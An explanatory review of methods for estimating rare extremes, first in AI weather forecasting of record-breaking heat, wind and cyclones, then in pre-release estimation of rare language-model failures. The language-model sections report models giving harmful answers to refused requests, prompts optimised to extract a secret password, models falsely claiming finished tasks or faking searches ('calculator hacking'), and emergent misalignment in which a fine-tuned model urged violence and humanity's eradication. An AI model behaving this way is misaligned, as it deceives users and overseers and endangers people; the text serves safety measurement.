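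The guarantee holds only over the long run, so the method may miss many times in a row just after a sudden change and make up for it later with very large sets. The method also needs the correct label after each prediction, which a hospital may not have for months. And it assumes that the largest possible set always contains the correct label, which is false for a photograph of a dog when the only labels are aeroplane, cat and truck. An engineer could add "something else" to the labels, but a set with all four would be correct for every photograph and wouldn't help tell a dog from a cat.

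## AI weather models and record-breaking weather

An AI weather model predicts numbers rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, so it can in principle forecast a temperature higher than any in its training data. But it may fail to do so when such a temperature is coming. In 2026 researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether models fail in this way, partly because they tested different things.

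Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for how the atmosphere moves and exchanges heat. The same equations apply on ordinary and record-breaking days. An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state 6 or 12 hours later, then repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI models run thousands of times faster than physics-based models and are often more accurate on average.

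### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained only on weaker tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) can forecast the strongest ones. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Because real gray swans are hard to find, the team created artificial ones by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train.

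Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every moment from the 1979 to 2015 ERA5 data when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed about a quarter of the data, including almost all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they kept one full training set and made another by removing a random quarter of the data but no strong storms. Two more sets left out strong storms from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic.

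The researchers trained five networks on each of the five sets and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all of which had pressures that fell below 970 hPa in ERA5. Each network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting conditions.

The networks trained on the full set or the randomly reduced set predicted these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The networks trained without strong storms did much worse. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened at first, then nearly leveled off around 988 hPa and barely went below 980 hPa. If the storm was already below 988 hPa when the forecast began, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

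In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on data that included strong storms predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, while every forecast from networks trained without strong storms kept it above 980 hPa. Forecasters would have had no warning of this error, because the networks trained without strong storms were as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

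The randomly reduced set shows that losing a quarter of the data did not cause the failure. Sun and colleagues also found that none of the networks reproduced the physical balance between wind and pressure near a cyclone's centre. Those trained on all the data still forecast the storms well, so the lack of balance is probably not the main cause either. A few forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

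This is strong evidence about FourCastNet and tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way. They did not test this because training 25 versions of a larger model would have been very expensive.

### Learning from other parts of the world

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and their strongest winds blow near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts, and very low pressure there often comes with weak winds.

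Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong storms in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic predicted that every test storm in the missing region would intensify, and they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. About half of the strong cyclones in the data were in the Western Pacific, so the networks trained without them also had far fewer examples to learn from.

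In April 2024, a storm dropped 259.5 millimetres of rain in 24 hours on one place in the United Arab Emirates, reportedly a national record. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport got 144 millimetres, about a year and a half's worth. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) also study the event in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*.

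The rain was unprecedented in Dubai, but the model's global training data included similar events in other regions. Sun and colleagues call this kind of success translocation, as distinct from extrapolation to an event stronger than any comparable one in the data. Hassanzadeh told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that the finding was encouraging and unexpected.

### Records of heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on a much larger set of events. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into grid cells a quarter of a degree across. For each cell and calendar month, they took the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for times in 2018 and 2020 with more extreme values. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.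 One heatwave can account for many of these heat records because it covers many cells and lasts for days.

They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four issue a single forecast without a range of uncertainty. Across all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), and the gap was largest at short lead times.

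The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit near the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

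### Why a perfect forecast can look too mild

AI models that issue a single forecast usually learn by minimising squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the outcomes that could follow from today's weather. This average will look too mild if someone checks it only on days that turned out to be extreme.

Suppose that the temperature, measured as a difference from normal, is

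Z = μ + ε,

where μ is the perfect average forecast and ε is the part that nobody can predict. If μ and ε are independent and normally distributed, and μ accounts for a share r of the variance of Z, then the average forecast on days with outcome z is

E[μ | Z = z] = r × z.

If half the variance is predictable, the best possible forecast shows, on average, only half of any departure from the mean. In a town where July afternoons average 25°C with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, that forecast averages 31°C on days that reach 37°C and 33°C on days that reach 41°C. The shortfall grows linearly, from 6 degrees to 8, even with no upper limit on the forecasts. The forecast is still unbiased, because the actual temperature averages 31°C on days with a forecast of 31°C.

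The perfect average forecast also predicts too few extremes. The town's temperature exceeds 37°C on about one July day in 740, but the forecast predicts this on only about one in 90,000.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove a more general version that doesn't require normal distributions. Keeping only the outcomes above a threshold discards lower ones that the forecast's average rightly included, so the forecast is too low for the outcomes that remain. For any given forecast, raising the threshold either widens this gap or leaves it unchanged.

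The effect is smaller at short lead times. If forecasts two days ahead typically miss by 1 degree, r is 1 − 1/16, or about 94 per cent, and the expected shortfall on a 37°C day is only 0.75 degrees. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues found therefore does not by itself establish an upper limit, but the selection effect may not fully explain it.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. As a check, they also selected times when both HRES and an AI model had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better.

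### Which record of the weather to trust

That check depends on what counts as the true weather. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues mostly judged the AI models against ERA5 and judged HRES against the HRES analysis, which is ECMWF's own estimate of current conditions. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES again did better on record-breaking weather.

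Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, checking every model against each data set. The table shows typical errors in two-day-ahead forecasts of the records in ERA5.

| Records | Data used as the truth | Error of HRES | Error of GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27°C | 1.42°C |
| Heat | HRES analysis | 0.87°C | 1.40°C |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s |
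| Wind | HRES analysis | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, each model did better than the other against the data it was most closely related to. The same reversal appeared at times when both models had forecast a heat record, so it did not come from selecting extremes after the fact. For wind records, HRES did better against both data sets.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, give another reason for HRES's smaller errors on records. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it isn't pulled towards the average. This explains why it forecasts about the right number of records, but it cannot fully explain the smaller errors. An ideal simulation μ + ε′, with its own independent error ε′, also averages r × z on days with outcome z, but ε′ makes its expected squared error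 on those days larger than that of the average forecast. HRES's advantage must therefore have some other source, such as the choice of data for heat or finer detail for wind.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converts each model's forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method, which avoids comparing an average with a single simulation. A forecast of 35°C can still be a useful warning if the temperature often turns out to be 40°C. In most settings, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes, even at record thresholds. The conversion used the same outcomes as the scoring, so a forecaster who didn't yet know those outcomes would probably do less well.

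### A score that counts the days without records

The fairest way to test forecasts of extremes is to ask for probabilities and score them on every day. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this for a quantity such as temperature:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, x is the actual temperature, and 1(x ≤ z) is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score is the Brier score for exceeding each temperature, added up over all temperatures. A lower score is better.

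The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the part above a threshold u, such as the old record:

twCRPS = ∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz.

Suppose the old record is 40°C. One forecaster expects 41°C, and another exaggerates by forecasting 43°C. Each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C.

| Forecast | Score if the day reaches 43°C | Score if it stays at or below 40°C |
|---|---|---|
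| Centred on 41°C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Centred on 43°C | 0.23 | 2.44 |

Exaggerating improves the score on a test that uses only record days. The threshold-weighted score also counts days without a record, when exaggerating makes the score worse. If these were the only two outcomes, the higher forecast would score better on average only if the chance of 43°C was above about 60 per cent.

The score is proper because researchers set the threshold from past data, before they know the outcome. It doesn't measure anything below the threshold, so they also need the ordinary CRPS to judge the rest of the forecast.

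### The replies of October 2026

Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which runs 50 forecasts at a time, and Google's WeatherNext 2, an AI model that runs 64. They found that 39 to 45 per cent of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, all 50 physics-based forecasts issued 12 hours earlier were too cool.

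These percentages exaggerate the advantage of AI. They cover only days that set records, and even a perfect ensemble would miss those more often than ordinary days. The physics-based ensemble also had too narrow a range. After Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to it, based on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, only 9 to 16 per cent of records lay above every forecast in the ensemble, about the same as for WeatherNext 2.

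The scores for all days are better evidence. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24 per cent lower than that of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, and correcting the ensemble closed only a little over half of this gap. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave a similar result. These comparisons used the HRES analysis as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth instead, the results were mixed, and only about half of the records in ERA5 were also records in the HRES analysis. But at 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 again did better, with a Brier score for records 10 per cent lower three days ahead.

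Van Velthoven and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and three other AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They scored the forecasts at the old record and at thresholds beyond it, set in steps based on how much each month's extreme varies from year to year. For heat two days ahead, the AI models' threshold-weighted scores were 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's at the record and 55 to 62 per cent better two standard deviations beyond it.

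This growing advantage comes mostly from days without such extreme heat. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat two standard deviations beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred, so it was penalised heavily for false alarms. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, counted by grid cell and time, and in those WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the ensemble's by ordinary CRPS. The thresholds also came from ERA5, which may have disadvantaged the ensemble because the ensemble's climate differs slightly from ERA5's.

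The AI models also did better on the extreme cold events themselves. In the 203 cases two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score for forecasts two days ahead was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (lower is better).

For wind, the AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble shrank at longer lead times and further beyond the record. WeatherNext 2 was 16 per cent better than the ensemble for winds at the record level when forecasting two days ahead, but 5 per cent worse for winds two standard deviations beyond the record when forecasting ten days ahead. One of the four AI models, a small version of Google's GenCast, did worse than the ensemble throughout.

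*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025 the AI model FGN, which underlies WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that could be compared. But the peak winds it forecast were too weak, while those of the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the HRES analysis on average.

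Good forecasts of a cyclone's path are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate because, as Sun and colleagues point out, the path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. Forecasts of peak winds that are too low are not clear evidence that a model fails to extrapolate, since its training data, ERA5, also underestimates cyclone winds and the model may have learned that error.

### Local records and the global training range

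For heat, the October studies show that the best AI ensembles now give better probabilities of local records than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. They also cast serious doubt on the idea that AI models in general cannot forecast beyond a local record. The studies do not show that these models can forecast events stronger than any comparable one in their training data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out such a limit.

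A local record may be well within the global training range. Britain first recorded 40°C in July 2022, but that temperature is common in other parts of the world. The records are also monthly, so a hot day in March can break one at a temperature common there in June. An AI model may forecast such a day using what it learned from other places or seasons, as GraphCast did with the rain in Dubai.

Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones across the whole tropics from the training data, so their networks had no comparable storm to learn from. The selection effect cannot explain the failure, because networks trained with strong storms did much better when tested on the same 20 storms. But FourCastNet issues single forecasts, and nobody has shown whether an AI ensemble trained without strong storms would give such storms a realistic probability.

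### The experiment that would decide

The most informative next step would be to repeat the removal experiment with an AI ensemble. Researchers would train one version on all the data, another with every event of a given kind above a cut-off strength removed worldwide, and a control with the same amount of data removed at random. They would compare the three by threshold-weighted CRPS above the cut-off and check whether forecast probabilities matched observed frequencies. If the version without strong events did nearly as well as the control, it could extrapolate. If it gave almost no probability to anything beyond the cut-off while the control did, the failure that Sun and colleagues found would apply to ensembles too. Removing the events from only one region would measure how much the model learns from other regions.

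Real weather provides too few extreme events for a precise answer, so it would be best to run the test in a simulated climate too. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) show how this could work in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They trained an AI model on 100 years of weather from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, then ran both models 50,000 times to compare how often they produced heatwaves. The AI model got the frequencies wrong even for roughly once-a-decade heatwaves. Its training data should have included several of these, so the errors did not come only from extrapolation. A removal experiment must therefore also check events below the cut-off.

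The AI model still helped identify which simulations were heading towards a heatwave. Lancelin and colleagues used it to decide which PlaSim runs to copy and which to stop, and with 400 runs at a time they could estimate the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. Extreme value theory, applied to the same number of ordinary runs, gave uncertainty ranges up to four times as wide.

Sun's and Zhang's teams also suggest adding extreme events produced this way to the training data of AI weather models. Giving rare events more weight in training helps only if the data already contain some. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the conditions before Hurricane Fiona in 2022 until a partly physics-based model simulated the storm turning towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with a lower central pressure than Sandy's. Such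 storms could be test cases, but the method doesn't estimate how likely they are, and the model's grid was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core.

Some forecasters already combine AI and physics-based models. For the July 2023 floods in North China, one team used Pangu-Weather's forecasts to set the conditions at the edges of a regional physics-based model. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, this gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model set those conditions. Most AI weather models still need physics-based models for their training data and starting conditions. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that AI forecasts would suffer if physics-based modelling declined.

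## Language models: estimating rare failures before release

Before releasing a language model, its developer wants to know how often it will fail. A language model answers a text, called a query or prompt, by generating one word or part of a word at a time, usually with some randomness at each step. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a failure with a probability of one in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day, but a test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it.

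Researchers have made good progress on estimating rare failures when people send the same kinds of queries after release as the developer tested. Failures that the test queries cannot produce are much harder to estimate.

### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

In an ordinary safety test, the developer asks each query once and counts the harmful answers. If there are none, the count doesn't show which queries were more likely to produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows a particular behaviour. Two queries may both get harmless answers even though one has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the other has one of one in a billion.

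The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, convert the elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, and 50 per cent has a score of 0.37. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm is often close to a straight line among the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

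This is the ξ = 0 case of the tail formula for trading losses, applied to the score. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose that, on the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 1 in a million, and one query in 1,000 has p above 1 in 10,000. Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor, here 1.5. One query in 10,000 should then have p above about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 should have p above 1 in 60. A developer who asked 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no failure.

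Jones and colleagues tested this with queries seeking information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to treating −ln p as log-normal.

| Forecast of the highest elicitation probability | Straight line | Log-normal |
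|---|---|---|
| Typical error | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight line errs on the cautious side, because its forecasts are too low less often than the half expected of an unbiased method. About 72 per cent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since its typical error was a factor of 50, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

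Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 per cent.

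A deployment can also be risky when no single query is very risky, because small risks add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each get one answer with a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Forecasts of this total risk from 1,000 test queries were typically off by a factor of 20, compared with about 300 for the log-normal.

These estimates assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but do not test what happens when it fails. They note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may start using it in new settings.

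### When the test lacks a rare kind of query

The fitted line can mislead even if the distribution of prompts stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that appears once in 100 million prompts and makes a model likely to comply with a forbidden request. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about 100. The line would be fitted only to the other prompts, so its estimate would leave out these failures.

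They deliberately created such a gap in a game where a language model must keep a password secret. A computer search had optimised 0.32 per cent of the prompts to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these, but a deployment set of 891 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one.

The line also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used it to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This result is a reason for caution about relying on the 34 per cent figure elsewhere. Jones and colleagues had used prompts that another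 language model wrote on request, which may be more uniform than prompts from the public.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model so that the line from the test set fits the highest scores in the deployment set. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six when the model was simply trained to keep the password secret. The method needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by getting worse. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent.

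The researchers tested the trained models only on new prompts of the kinds used in training, so a forecast may still fail for other kinds of prompts.

### Asking the same query 10,000 times

A developer can also underestimate risk by sampling too few answers to each query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they first generated one answer by choosing the most probable word at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or not.

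| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts, so the 74 per cent does not mean that Llama usually answers harmfully. But the single-answer test showed no difference between Llama and Qwen and made both look far safer than they would be against a user who keeps trying.

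Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. This is a standard statistical method that draws samples from a second distribution, in which the rare event is more common, and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the second distribution, the estimate is the average over the sampled answers of

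h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose that harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the second distribution, and that each harmful answer has a ratio p/q of 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples from the second distribution would be harmful, giving an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13 per cent of that value. If the developer sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, the chance of seeing no harmful answer would be 95 per cent.

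In practice, the ratios vary from answer to answer, and the reduction in samples is smaller than in this example. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to match its results. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The method works only if the second distribution gives some probability to every answer that the original model can produce. If it gives some harmful answers zero probability, the samples never contain them and the estimate is too low, however many samples the developer draws. Mixing some of the original distribution into the second one prevents this.

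The condition is necessary but may not be enough. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) describe under-coverage, in which the second distribution includes an important kind of failure but makes it far too rare. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000, and the second distribution raises one kind to 10 per cent but lowers the other to one in a million. If each test uses 500 samples, about 1,999 out of 2,000 tests will miss the second kind and give an estimate of about half the true risk. The remaining test will give an estimate of about 10 per cent, which is 1,000 times too high. The estimate is right on average, but nearly every developer who uses this method will get an answer that is too low.

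Small changes in wording can also greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword the requests without trying to trick the target. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 1.5 in 1,000. A very low risk for one query is therefore weak evidence about the risk when the same question is worded differently. The higher estimate is easy to check by direct sampling, but the lower one is too small to check that way.

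### Other estimators from 2026

Later estimators reach rarer events or need less access to the model. Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for fairly small models and for events whose true rates they could work out independently. For the rarest events in their simplest setting, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling.

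Liu and colleagues sample from the original model, without a second distribution. Their method pauses the model partway through many answers, drops some of the common, harmless beginnings, and copies those that look more likely to end in failure. Each copy carries only part of the weight of the beginning it came from, so the estimate stays unbiased. The method saves computation only if signs of the failure appear early in the answer. Lancelin and colleagues used a similar idea to find rare heatwaves in a climate model.

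An estimator that finds no failures may return a probability of zero, which makes some common scores infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a proper scoring rule that stays finite and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. The best estimator in the paper's tests depended on that choice. For a catastrophic failure, a method that tends to overestimate the probability may be preferable to a more accurate one.

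*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no access to a model's inner workings. The method draws prompts from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often people will see the behaviour. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models with accuracies above 99.9 per cent on the same task can have failure rates that differ by a factor of 2.4.

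### Replaying real conversations

A more direct way to get realistic queries is to take them from the previous model's users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team samples recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another language model checks it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After release, the team runs the same check on real conversations.

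The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were mainly kinds of harmful content, such as hate or advice on violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or lying about the results of a search.

OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The team compared these prompts with the simulation on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases, which gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these 13 (92 per cent) and the difficult prompts for seven (54 per cent). Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where they had produced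 no violations in any model and so could not predict a change.

For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly eight times and the difficult prompts did so nine times. This weakness is minor, because a developer has little need to know the direction of a change that hardly matters.

The simulation did less well against the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, the model before it. Its estimates were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average logarithmic score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better than this assumption, but the result did not support their prediction.

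They emphasise that the simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison selects categories by their outcome, like testing weather forecasts only on record-breaking days. The previous rate must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. The simulation was more accurate in only three of the other nine. Its advantage is that it can predict a change, which the previous rate never can, but the developer must then decide which predictions to believe.

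The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after the release, it replaced them with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so the later forecasts are still a fair test of the method.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases with forecasts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a better forecast.

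An error like this can arise because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model works. To separate the two causes, the team also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own release. Write F for the original forecast, G for the rate in this second simulation and R for the real rate. Then

F/R = (F/G) × (G/R).

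The ratio F/G measures the effect of the changed conversations by comparing old conversations with new ones in the same simulation. G/R measures the effect of the test environment by comparing the simulation with reality on the same kind of conversation. The two errors can partly cancel.

The largest errors came mostly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software used for the public. OpenAI has since corrected this difference.

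This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what people will ask. But the evidence comes from one release, and GPT-5.4 was not a radically different product from GPT-5.2. The team warns that the results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden large change in what a model can do. If a new model could suddenly run a business or a laboratory, people would have kinds of conversations with it that are not in the old logs.

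Models that use tools are also harder to simulate. A web search gives different results a month later, and letting an unreleased model edit real files could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. For coding work by OpenAI staff, the team used another language model to imitate the tools. A judge was shown one real and one imitated continuation, and at first it mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original tool results, a copy of the code and other records, the error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

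Outsiders do not have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent logs. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on common misbehaviour.

Deployment simulation alone cannot measure the rarest failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would still occur 12,500 times daily. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Importance sampling could help, but only for failures that someone has already defined.

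### Misbehaviour that has no category yet

The 20 rates cover only the misbehaviour on OpenAI's list. To look for new kinds, the team runs an automated audit of the simulated replies before fixing the categories. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later audit of a simulation of that release detected it.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003 per cent of cases, or one in 35,000. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that common would appear 20 times on average and would have a 99.5 per cent chance of appearing at least ten times. The conclusion depends on the audit noticing every new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times.

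That assumption is the weak part of the argument. The team acknowledges that its evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from a single, fairly common behaviour. A subtle form of manipulation might appear hundreds of times without the auditing model flagging it. A larger sample would not help, and neither would a Good-Turing estimate of unseen kinds, which can count only the kinds that someone recognises.

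### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They generally expect this to change how the model does the task in those examples and little else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception that Betley and colleagues found. After being fine-tuned only on insecure computer code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money and argued for eradicating humanity.

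Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappears if the training examples present the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not explain it. Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice, medical or otherwise, and even on data in which each example looks harmless.

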